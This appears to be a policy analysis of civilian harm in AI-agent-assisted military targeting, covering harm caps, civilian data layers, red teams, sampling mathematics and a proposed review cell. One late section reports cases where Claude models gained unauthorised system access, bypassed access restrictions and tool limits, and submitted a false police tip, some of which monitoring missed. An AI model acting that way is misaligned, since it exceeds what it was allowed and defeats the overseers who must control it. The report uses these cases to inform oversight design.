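The order shows how easily the authority that sets a limit can remove it, but it was in force too briefly to show reliably whether such limits restrain officers. To help a limit last, a command could require any change to have a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the chain of command for the strikes.

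### Whether a cap does more good than harm

The best reason to set a cap is that it requires someone to make a decision that nobody otherwise has to make. Georgetown Law and the University of Oxford, partners in a research project on cumulative civilian harm, call the law's failure to cover harm that builds up over many attacks a "blind spot". A cap agreed before the campaign also gives a staff officer grounds to raise cumulative harm when everyone is under pressure to keep going.

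Critics can reply that the number rests on unreliable estimates, and Israel's experience supports them. Kingsley writes that the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. Officers then typically assumed that the residents of a building had left at the same rate as their neighbours. That assumption failed when the phone network went down or when displaced families crowded into one house. On November 16, 2023, a strike hit a house in a largely empty neighbourhood. Two survivors said that 52 people were sheltering in the house and that at least 42 of them died. The formula would have produced an estimate of only a handful of civilians, and a running total would have included that estimate instead of the actual number.

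But bad estimates undermine the approval of individual strikes just as much, so the problem is mainly a reason to check the estimates. A running total can help do this. If 2,000 strikes have a combined estimate of 200 deaths and credible reports point to 600, the estimation method is probably wrong, even though no single strike could prove it. This comparison requires counting the dead, which the Israeli military rarely did in its reviews, according to officers who spoke to the Times.

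Officers may also treat a cap as permission to use the full allowance. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the newspaper that mid-ranking officers might have read the 500 as a quota they had to reach. AI agents could make this worse. If a command instructs an agent to find the most valuable set of targets that fits under the limit, the agent will probably use the whole allowance each day. People would be tempted to lower their estimates as the allowance ran out. Both problems should show up in the data, for example as daily totals that cluster just below the limit and estimates that fall late in the day.

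Another objection is that a single number cannot reflect the military value of each strike. An article in War on the Rocks on Israel's campaign argues that "excessive" harm in the law of war is a judgment about context, not a mathematical threshold. Under a strict cap, strikes on minor targets in the morning could use up the day's allowance and rule out a later attack on a missile launcher about to fire on a city. An unlawful strike could also look acceptable because it fell within the limit.

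These objections are strong against a cap that bans every strike above it or excuses every strike below it. They are much weaker against a cap that triggers a review, provided that every strike still needs its own justification and the commander can continue after giving reasons. The review would add delay, and in an emergency it might have to follow the strike. These drawbacks seem acceptable because the review would make sure that a commander considers the total when it reaches 300 expected deaths, before it reaches 600. The integrating review cell, a group that would examine combined effects during operations, could prepare the decision.

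### The civilian layer in Maven

Dependency records and running totals are useful only if they reach the people and software that prepare strikes. The civilian layer that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed for Maven's map is a step toward this and builds on experiments by the Army's Civil Affairs troops. The Department of War reports that the underlying model can support targeting, intelligence and planning. It also reports that one of the center's specialists adapted the model during a tabletop exercise with the Army's V Corps and a larger exercise with III Corps. Another specialist prepared a version for staff at combatant commands. The report covers the year to September 2025, so it does not establish how Central Command used the layer against Iran.

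Such a layer can change how officers read evidence about a target. Lewis and colleagues explain that if a building or vehicle has no known identity, a report that it is a threat becomes the first thing anyone knows about it. If the system already marks it as civilian, the same report conflicts with that label, and someone has to resolve the conflict. In 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other people, seven of them children. Before the strike, the aid worker had spent several hours at the office of a US-funded aid organisation, but the people who made the decision did not recognise what the building was. The CNA study suggests that they might have called off the strike if they had.

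The department does not list the data in the layer. If the layer shows hospitals and substations as separate points, it could help with the Kabul problem but not with the three substations.

Civilian data also goes out of date quickly, partly because of the strikes themselves. Suppose that bombing in one district of the invented case drives 5,000 people into warehouses in the next, and staff update the layer once a week. The command could approve as many as 1,400 strikes between updates. Agents that rank targets, estimate casualties or write the summary for the approving officer would all read the layer and treat the warehouses as empty, so their files would all contain the same error. Moving civilians are even harder to record. In Iraq, the US no-strike list could hold a clinic's address but not an aid convoy's route, so staff did not keep the routes.

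Missing data may be more dangerous than old data because it is harder to notice. A blank area on the map could mean that nobody lives there or that nobody has looked. If the software treats the blank as zero, a strike will appear safer the less the command knows about the area. Each entry should therefore carry a date and a source, "unknown" should be a separate value from zero, and agents should return a file to a person when the data is missing or too old. A command could detect remaining faults by checking for repeated reports of casualties in places where the map showed nobody.

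Software may help keep the layer current. The center tested a prototype of its AI assistant for civilian data, linked to Maven, in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercise. Civil affairs staff cut the time they spent validating civilian information by 97 per cent. The department gives no figures for accuracy, and an exercise may be a poor place to measure it, because the center's own observers found that military exercises generally lacked a realistic civilian environment.

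## Using red teams to challenge targets and the process behind them

A military red team is an independent group that looks for mistakes in a command's plans and target identifications. (AI companies use the term differently, for testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses.) Under the Action Plan, a military red team's main purpose in targeting is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits an existing belief and explain away the rest. When AI agents prepare the target files, the red team also has to examine what the files have in common, because one old database entry or badly worded instruction can put the same mistake into hundreds of them.

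### What Objective 5 asks for

Objective 5 of the Action Plan addresses target misidentification, which the plan describes as a potentially frequent cause of civilian harm. Under this objective, the Department of Defense tells combatant commands to write red-team procedures suited to their own operations. Red teaming is to be independent and continuous, and at times "a deliberate step during the joint targeting cycle". A team could therefore follow a campaign from the first planning meeting and also review targets at a set point in the process, for instance after a building is identified and before anyone decides to strike it.

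The plan defines a red team as a group of trained members who explore alternatives from the perspective of the enemy, the civilian environment and others. They may act as devil's advocates, arguing against a proposal whatever they think of it, but they normally support planning, operations and intelligence. Smaller headquarters can assemble a team when they need one.

The definition makes the red team a staff that supports decisions, and nothing in Objective 5 gives that staff the power to stop a strike. The plan also does not explain what independence requires. If the officer who runs targeting also writes the performance reviews of red team members, they have a reason to keep their objections mild.

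Objective 5 also requires each command to publish a policy on positive identification, the standard that a target must meet before an attack. The policy must cover the sources behind an identification and the level of certainty needed about a target's location and function. These are separate questions because a command can know exactly where a building is but have years-old information about who uses it. The plan also requires the Joint Staff to standardise terms for certainty. This would help with agents too, because an agent that merges two reports can turn weak evidence into a confident summary if "probable" means 60 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other.

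According to the Department of War, Central Command used red-team analysts alongside the Civilian Environment Team's analysts in targeting for the Operation Poseidon Archer campaign, and later described the arrangement to other commands at a classified meeting. The one-line public account gives no number of targets that the analysts challenged or that commanders changed as a result. It is evidence that a command can include a red team in targeting, but not that the team prevented any harm.

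### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, US forces were watching for another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, the aid worker who died in the strike. The people watching the drone video interpreted ordinary parts of his working day, such as loading containers into the car, as preparations for a bombing.

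The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented the findings that November. Said found no violation of law, including the law of war, and attributed the mistake to errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the site two minutes before launch, although Said thought that someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. The review recommended measures against confirmation bias in the cells that run strikes, better sharing of information about the mission, and a reassessment of how forces check for civilians before they fire. Said wanted people alongside the strike team whose job would be to question its conclusions, and Objective 5 included much the same idea nine months later.

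A good challenger in Kabul would have asked which observations could tell an attacker from an aid worker. In terms of probability, each new piece of evidence should multiply the odds that the driver is an attacker by this ratio:

chance of seeing the evidence if the driver is an attacker ÷ chance of seeing it if the driver is a civilian

If a charity's driver is as likely to load containers into a car as an enemy cell's driver, the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it happen shouldn't change the odds that the car belongs to the cell. Ten such observations would make the file longer, but the case would be no stronger. An AI agent could make this problem worse, because it can collect consistent but uninformative details much faster than a person can. If it is told to find evidence that a vehicle belongs to an enemy cell, it may never look for evidence that the vehicle belongs to a charity.

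### The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites Iranian health officials who put the dead at more than 165.

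The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the base, according to an Associated Press assessment of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Iran later fenced the school off and converted it. A Washington Post analysis, also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from 2017. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) reported that the attack also hit a nearby health clinic. The New York Times (2026) concluded that a precision strike damaged the school around the time of attacks on the base, and verified a video of a US-made Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base.

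The Pentagon had published no findings by November 26. Its independent investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A general from outside Central Command led it. Lawmakers told reporters that the general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the nearly finished document withheld until after November 3 at the earliest.

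Public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials and press accounts of unpublished work. In March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data might have led to the strike. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, later reported that a note identifying the site as a school had been missed and that the target databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency had flaws. One of these databases is the Modernized Integrated Database. Under the Action Plan, the Pentagon was to add information about civilians to it. The agency did not directly address the flaws but said its analysts were thorough.

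Press accounts disagree most about AI's role. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates its story, which reports that the unreleased review named old intelligence, cuts to civilian harm staff and reliance on Palantir's software as contributing causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) lists similar causes, and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) names outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. But Semafor's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target.

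These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People may have failed to update a database, and Maven may then have passed the old entry to other people who trusted it. In that case, the software would have worked as designed but still helped spread the error. Until the Pentagon releases the review, outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed or whether an AI agent handled the file at all.

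For a red team, the old entry matters more than the argument over blame. Semafor reported that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Several reviewers could have checked the file carefully and agreed, because they all started from the same description of the building. Someone outside that process could have asked when anyone had last confirmed what the building was for, and public images might have been enough to raise doubts.

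### Challenging targets, sources and approvals

Larry Lewis, a former adviser on civilian harm to the State and Defense departments, told O'Connor that harm to civilians "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up these errors. A red team looking for such assumptions in an agent workflow has to work at more than one level. The Action Plan does not prescribe a method for agents, so the following table is a proposal.

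| What the team challenges | Main question | What it must see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single target | What else could this building or person be? | Original images and reports with their dates, including material the agent left out | After identification and before authorisation |
| Shared sources, instructions and assumptions | Could one fault affect many files? | Every database, model version and written instruction, and a list of the files that used each | Before the first strike, after any change, and whenever a target proves wrong |
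| The pattern of approvals | Are people still checking? | How long each file stayed open, and who approved, edited or returned it | Every day |

When a red team reviews a single target, analysts should start with the raw evidence, write down what they think the building is, and only then compare their answer with the file. If they read the agent's summary first, they are likely to look for reasons to agree with it. They should also record what would change their minds. For a suspected drone store in the invented case, that might be children arriving every morning or a recent image of a sign on the gate. If nobody has looked for such evidence, its absence from the file means little.

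The team then has to examine how the file was produced. Suppose an agent's instructions tell it to list every building inside an enemy compound as military unless a record shows otherwise. The agent would list a school that opened in a compound after the last update, and would make the same error with every similar conversion in the country. The team can test the instruction by changing it and running the same files again. If 30 buildings drop off the list when the agent must find recent evidence of military use, those 30 need a closer look. The team can also give the agents old data about places whose current use the team knows, and check whether they detect the conflict.

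The red team needs information from outside the workflow, such as commercial satellite images, public maps or people who know the area. A second agent that uses the same database is no substitute. The team also needs a list of the files that used each source, so that when it finds an outdated database, it can identify which of the next day's strikes depend on it.

Approval records can also show when reviewers are approving files too quickly to check them properly. An officer who approves 80 files in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London warned in MyJoyOnline that putting speed and scale first leaves very little time for meaningful verification, and that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to rely on it. The red team can test for this by placing files with known errors among the real ones and counting how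 many the reviewers catch. The command would have to ensure that no test file could lead to a strike.

Red teams also need a procedure for getting their objections answered. The officer who wants the strike could be required to answer each objection in writing, with the commander deciding if the red team is not satisfied. If a missile launcher is about to fire, the exchange might last a minute and be written up afterward, but there is rarely a good reason to skip it for a building that has been on a target list for months. Reviewers could also use these records to detect failures in the process. If the team raises hundreds of objections and no target ever changes, either the objections are poor or the command is ignoring them, and someone senior should find out which.

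Even this modest procedure takes a lot of time. If each target in the invented case needs 20 minutes, reviewing 50 takes almost 17 hours of work each day, more than the two analysts the Action Plan first planned for each command could do in normal shifts. Reviewing all 200 would take about 67 hours, so the team will have to choose which targets to review.

### What a random sample can catch

Suppose that 2 of the invented command's 200 daily targets are wrong. The red team picks 50 at random, and for now assume that it always recognises an error in a file it reviews. The chance that it misses both wrong targets is:

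150/200 × 149/199 ≈ 0.56

The team therefore has about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong target that day. Over a week, this rises to about 98 per cent, because the chance of finding none is 0.56 to the power of seven, or about 2 per cent.

The second figure alone might give a commander false confidence, because a team that reviews a quarter of the files will catch, on average, only a quarter of the errors. Of the week's 14 wrong targets, it would stop an average of 3.5 and miss 10.5. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping both wrong targets on a single day, it would have to review 195 of the 200 files. Random sampling is therefore better suited to detecting that something is wrong than to preventing wrong strikes.

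The team's response to its first find makes a much bigger difference. Suppose it discovers that a target is a school and, instead of just removing the file, traces the mistake to a building database that nobody has updated for ten years. Twenty of each day's files rely on that database, including both of the wrong ones. From then on, the team checks all 20 as well as its usual sample, and no more errors from that source get through.

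The next table gives the average number of wrong targets that would pass in the invented case, assuming the team finishes tracing an error before that day's strikes begin.

| Period | Wrong targets | Pass if the team only removes what it finds | Pass if all errors share one source and the team traces it | Pass if half the errors share one source and the team traces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14 | 10.5 | 2.5 | 7.8 |
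| 30 days | 60 | 45 | 2.6 | 25.5 |

When all the errors share a source, almost all the harm comes in the first few days, before the team's first find, so the total barely rises between the first week and the end of the month. Speed also matters, because if the list of affected files arrives only the next morning, about 3.4 wrong targets pass in the first week instead of 2.5. Tracing cannot help with unrelated mistakes, as the last column shows, but it would still cut the month's wrong strikes by more than 40 per cent.

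International Business Times UK reports that, according to the unreleased inquiry, US personnel knew within hours of the Minab strike that they had hit a school. If so, the command could have asked which other targets were based on equally old descriptions before thousands more strikes took place. Officials have not said whether anyone asked.

Minab also shows the limits of picking files at random. With more than 1,000 targets that day, a random sample of 50 would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of including any particular one. A team could do better by starting with the files most likely to be wrong, such as those with no recent evidence of what a building is used for, or those close to a place where children gather. It should still check some files at random, because a list of known warning signs covers only the mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

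### Experiments on errors, automation and dissent

The assumption that reviewers always recognise an error is optimistic. Few public experiments have involved real targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

People often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated pictures of luggage. When half the bags contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of them. When only 1 bag in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent. The invented command's targets are wrong at the same rate, 2 in 200. If its red team also missed 30 per cent of the wrong targets in its sample, its daily chance of finding at least one would fall from 44 to 32 per cent, and between 11 and 12 of the week's 14 wrong targets would pass.

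Advice from software also brings automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, with suggestions supposedly from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct, but only about 20 per cent when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better but still dropped from 82 to 46 per cent.

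*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, reports a similar effect with language models. The study randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, to two groups. Both worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was about 73 per cent in that group and 85 per cent in the group that received sound advice. The errors lowered accuracy despite the physicians' training, although the study cannot show how they would have done without it.

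In the experiment closest to targeting, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to a new tool might therefore make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

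Formal dissent helps, but less than real disagreement. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey, reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups had a real disagreement from the start, and some used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the assigned role to reduce the groups' bias towards information that supported their favourite option. This is a reason to staff a red team with people who know different things, such as an engineer or someone who has lived in the region, and to let them reach a view before they hear the command's.

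Checklists of analytic steps have an even weaker record. Objective 5 lists "structured analytic techniques" among its remedies for bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst compares each piece of evidence with every possible explanation. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom used the technique. Those trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent.

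These percentages should not be used directly in a targeting plan. Radiologists saw wrong advice in 12 of 50 cases, far more often than the invented command's officers would, and the volunteers with the luggage pictures had no colleagues or lawyers to consult. Targeting staff have more training and much more at stake. They work longer hours and under enemy pressure, and they may never learn that they were wrong, whereas an experimenter always knows the right answer. Reviewers in a strike cell will probably still miss some errors, and more when software makes a confident suggestion. An assigned critic probably will not fully make up for this, but the size of each of these effects in a strike cell is unknown.

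A command could run an exercise to test whether seeing the raw evidence first or working with a red team helps reviewers catch errors. It could give the same target files, some with planted errors, to three groups: reviewers who see the agent's summary first, reviewers who see the raw evidence first, and reviewers who work with a red team. A few hundred files would be enough to reveal large differences. The command should also count how many good targets each group rejects, because a red team that objected to every target would catch every error but be useless to the commander.

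## Reviewing the combined effect while operations run

During a campaign, the red team may know that a building database is out of date, the Civilian Environment Team may know that a hospital has two power sources left, and the assessment cell may know that reports of deaths keep coming from one district. The commander can use all of this information only if someone combines it before the next strikes. US headquarters already hold regular meetings where staff could do this, but neither the Action Plan nor Instruction 3000.17 assigns responsibility for judging cumulative effects to any of those meetings.

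### The boards that already meet

The main regular meeting on targets is usually the joint targeting coordination board. *JP 3-60* (2018), the military's joint doctrine on targeting, sets out who attends, a sample agenda and a working group on targeting. The deputy commander or another senior officer typically chairs the board once a day. Intelligence, operations, planning and legal staff attend, as do representatives of the air, land, naval and special operations forces. They bring the commander's priorities, proposed target lists and recent strike results, and decide what matters most over the next few days. Because lower-level staff handle most individual target files, the board already takes a wide view, but mainly to check that the strikes serve the commander's objectives.

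Some headquarters hold a joint effects coordination board, which has much the same members and inputs and meets on a schedule that each command sets. The board usually considers means such as cyber operations and jamming together with bombs and missiles, so someone there is more likely to notice that a cyber operation and two strikes have all damaged the same telephone network.

The working groups that prepare targets tend to plan one day at a time. *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, an article on Army targeting, describes a division's working group as a regular meeting that coordinates targets for a specific day's air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. This is a practical way to allocate aircraft, but harm that builds up over three weeks is outside the scope of any one day's meeting.

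The response officer also convenes a civilian harm working group. In the Action Plan, the Department of Defense assigned these groups to build civilian protection into a command's other work, and told the Joint Staff to add them to the doctrine on joint operations and task force headquarters. The passages that create the groups do not specify their members, their inputs or how often they meet. A group that met once a month could improve procedures but would rarely discuss a strike before it happened.

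In Instruction 3000.17, the Department of Defense lists both kinds of board among the meetings that an assessment cell may join, "as determined by the command". A commander can therefore include the cell or leave it out. The Action Plan also directs the Joint Staff to revise targeting doctrine so that staff apply the cells' analysis during operations.

### What an integrating review cell would add

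Together, the two Pentagon documents provide most of the groups that an integrating review cell would need, including the Civilian Environment Team, the red team and the assessment cell. But neither document creates such a cell to examine combined effects during operations. They leave each commander to decide whether these groups work together and whether anyone has to consider their findings.

Lewis and colleagues give a reason to connect them. Their study draws on CNA's analysis of more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the past two decades, which identified four general types of failure. One was a breakdown in communication or command, where often somebody knew a detail that would have stopped the attack if more people had heard it. The problem is probably worse for cumulative effects than for individual incidents like these, because the relevant details may be spread across 50 files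 and mean little to the people who hold them.

The same study recommends that the Pentagon learn to assess harm across a whole campaign, since examining every incident is not feasible in a large war. It also offers a model for headquarters that need to spot risks to civilians quickly and change their operations "in stride". A command could use an integrating review cell to do this for agent-prepared strikes, but it would have to settle several questions about the cell's design.

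### Members, independence and access to records

The integrating cell would need an engineer from the Civilian Environment Team, analysts from the red team and the assessment cell, an operations officer who knows the strike schedule, and a lawyer on call. The Instruction calls for assessment cells with expertise in intelligence, joint fires, civil-military relations and post-strike assessment, and knowledge of the local language and culture. That list includes no one who can work out why an agent produced a particular file, so the integrating cell should add a specialist in the software.

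A broad membership makes it more likely that someone will recognise that a detail matters, but it also takes scarce people away from their own teams. Keeping three people on duty around the clock would take nine people working eight-hour shifts with no days off, almost as many as the ten who once made up Central Command's whole civilian harm team. A smaller command might keep one person on watch and call the others when a trigger is met.

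Independence can also leave the cell less informed. If the cell reports to the officer who runs targeting, it will hear about changes early, but its members may hesitate to slow work that the officer's own performance depends on. A cell outside the command can object more easily but will have more trouble learning what is about to happen. For assessments after a strike, the Instruction excludes anyone directly involved in the event. The cell could adopt a similar rule by barring its members from preparing or approving targets, while keeping their desks in the operations centre. It could report to the chief of staff, particularly where the deputy commander chairs the targeting board.

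The cell should also have direct access to agent records, including each agent's instructions, the sources and model version it used, and the files that people rejected. Otherwise, it would have to rely on the agents' own summaries. The Action Plan envisages command systems that can "capture the digital footprint of operations" for later reviews and investigations, but the cell would need those records within minutes.

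There are good reasons to limit this access, as some files draw on secret sources that few people may see, and a central store of every planned strike would be a valuable target for spies. Nobody could read every record either, because the invented command's agents take 24,000 actions a day. The cell should therefore start from the red team's list of files by source, with each file's location and nearby services added, and open a full record only when it has a reason to. If a source is too secret to name, a code would still let the cell count the files that depend on it.

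### The power to advise, pause, narrow or refer

Whether the cell makes a difference will depend largely on what it can do when it finds a problem. The table lists four powers a commander could give it.

| Power | What the cell could do | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Send a warning to the operations staff | Needs little new authority and rarely delays a strike | Busy officers can ignore it without recording why |
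| Pause | Hold named files for up to four hours | Prevents harm while analysts check the files | A mobile target may escape, and an enemy could provoke pauses with false reports |
| Narrow a task | Restrict what agents may do, for example by barring a database | Corrects the cause of an error across many files | May remove sound targets, and an agent may reach the barred data by another route |
| Refer to the commander | Ask a written question that the commander must answer | Leaves difficult trade-offs with the person responsible for them | Takes up scarce time, and frequent referrals may become a formality |

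Advice alone is probably too weak for a high-volume workflow, because many strikes could go ahead before anyone reads the warning. An unlimited power to pause is too broad, since a small staff group could stop a campaign without knowing its full military purpose. A reasonable compromise would let the cell pause only files that share a suspected fault or threaten the same service. The pause would end after four hours unless the commander extended it, and would not apply to strikes defending troops under attack.

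When the cell narrows a task, it should check whether the restriction worked. If it bars a building database, for example, the agents might rely on an older copy or on reports that quote it, so the cell should rerun some of the files and check the records. It should also tell the targeting staff about the restriction, because they might otherwise take a sudden drop in proposed targets as a sign that the enemy has moved.

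### Triggers for a review

Agreed triggers require a review when certain facts appear, so the cell does not have to review everything, which would overwhelm it, or wait for someone to feel uneasy, which would often make it act too late. All the figures that follow come from the invented case.

The simplest trigger is the campaign limit of 300 expected deaths. At 20 expected deaths a day, a warning at 240 would come three days before the limit and give the cell time to prepare the commander's decision. If the command then doubled its pace to 40 a day, it would reach the limit in a day and a half. The warning should therefore depend on the days left at the current pace, not on a fixed share of the limit.

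The cell might also start a review whenever three strikes in a week hit things that help supply the same hospital or pumping station. This count can include targets that a record of power sources would leave out, such as the bridge that repair crews use or the yard that holds spare transformers. Some of these clusters will be coincidences. Suppose the command tracks 100 services, and 70 of a week's 1,400 strikes each hit something that supplies one of them. If those hits fell at random, about three services would reach the threshold each week. The cell could look into three cases, and a week with ten would be a strong sign that the campaign was wearing down civilian services.

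A trigger based only on how many files rely on one source could go off every morning, since all 200 of a day's estimates may use the same population map, and people would soon ignore it. The count would work better combined with a reason to doubt the source. The cell should trace every file that uses a source when a target based on that source proves wrong, when the source's data passes an agreed age, or when engineers replace the model that reads it.

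The last trigger is a change in how people approve files. Suppose officers normally spend a median of 12 minutes on each file and send back 10 of 200 files a day. If the median falls to four minutes and they send back only one, the cell should give a sample of approved files to fresh reviewers. If those reviewers find errors, the cell could ask the commander to limit how many files one officer may approve in an hour.

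These triggers detect different problems, and each will miss some. For example, a slow loss of clean water might involve only two strikes and an unrelated pump failure. So the response officer, the red team and any member of the targeting staff should also be able to request a review. Statistical alarms can detect weaker patterns once the command has enough data.

### One day between board meetings

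On day 9, the invented command's targeting board meets at 08:00. Strikes continue at an even pace of about eight an hour.

| Time | What happens | Strikes since the board met |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The board discusses recent strikes and the next few days' targets | 0 |
| 10:00 | A damage analyst realises that a building listed as a warehouse was a clinic | 17 |
| 11:00 | The cell traces the mistake to a database behind 20 of the day's 200 files and pauses those that remain | 25 |
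| 14:00 | Two analysts finish checking the paused files against recent images | 50 |
| 08:00, day 10 | The board meets again | 200 |

If the command did not consider the analyst's discovery until the next board, it would carry out another 183 strikes first, about 18 of them based on the faulty database. With the cell at work, only about one more strike based on that database goes ahead before the pause.

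The pause causes little delay. At 20 minutes a file, two analysts can check the remaining 17 or 18 files in about three hours. Only two or three of those strikes were due in that time, and the command's other strikes continue. This is a favourable case because it assumes that the cell has a list of files by source and can get recent images quickly. Without the list, the cell would have to choose between pausing every strike and letting the faulty files through.

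In practice, somebody would probably phone a senior officer about a clinic at once. The signs that matter most for cumulative effects are less dramatic, such as a third power cut in the same district or a reviewer's suspicion that a map is old, and people are more likely to leave those for the meeting.

Because staff plan ahead, a daily board's decisions can also miss strikes that are already in the queue. If staff prepare targets over three days, the queue holds about 600 strikes whenever the board meets. The board could decide to spare a substation from then on and still leave two strikes on it in files that officers approved the day before. Any decision about cumulative effects therefore has to apply to approved files as well as new ones.

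### Supervising many agents: Anthropic's experience in 2026

Two reports from the AI company Anthropic show how hard it can be to find a few harmful actions among a very large number of agent records. They cover only one company's experience, so they can't establish how well people usually supervise agents, but they describe specific failures that a review cell would have to avoid.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The company found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. It missed the fourth, from January, because the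 AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set of them. Staff discovered that set in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 working years, so people can supervise at this scale only by deciding what the software should look for and checking how reliably it finds it.

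A military review cell could learn two things from this. The first search failed because of what it left out. Such a gap is hard to notice from the results, and this one emerged only when staff assembled records for an outsider. One evaluation partner had also built all four tests, so a trigger that counted incidents by source would have pointed reviewers to that partner's other tests. Using Claude to review Claude's work carries a further risk, because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the model it reviews.

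The other report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), lists four kinds of less serious actions that were harder to spot. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved websites of U.S. federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

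One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, the model filled out a form on a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and had not been forwarded to them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

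In the invented case, a warning that slow would have arrived 51 days after the 30-day campaign ended. A military command can learn more from this delay than from the false tip itself. An action can be recorded without anyone checking the record in time, and the organisation on the receiving end may not notice anything unusual either. A spam label limited the damage from the tip, but there is no such filter after a strike is wrongly approved.

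Most of the actions were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Narrowing a task by telling agents to stop using a source may therefore not be enough. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This measure is blunt, but it does not depend on the model's cooperation. A review cell that wanted to bar a database would likewise do better to remove the agents' access than to tell them not to use it.

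These cases are good evidence that a targeting agent could get around a restriction, and that a developer with full access to its own records can take months to find out. They don't show how often a targeting agent would do so, because although Claude was the model in Maven when the Iran campaign began, agents that browse random websites in a test do a very different job from software inside a military network. People also approve strikes, whereas nobody seems to have approved the police form before Claude submitted it.

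### Would the cell slow commanders or blur their responsibility?

Commanders have reason to worry about a staff group that can hold up their strikes. A missile launcher may move within minutes, and an hour's delay could give it time to fire and kill people. An enemy that learned what triggers a pause could plant false reports of civilian deaths to protect its forces. Under the Instruction, assessment cells are to watch for deliberate disinformation, and an enemy would have more reason to aim it at a cell that could pause strikes.

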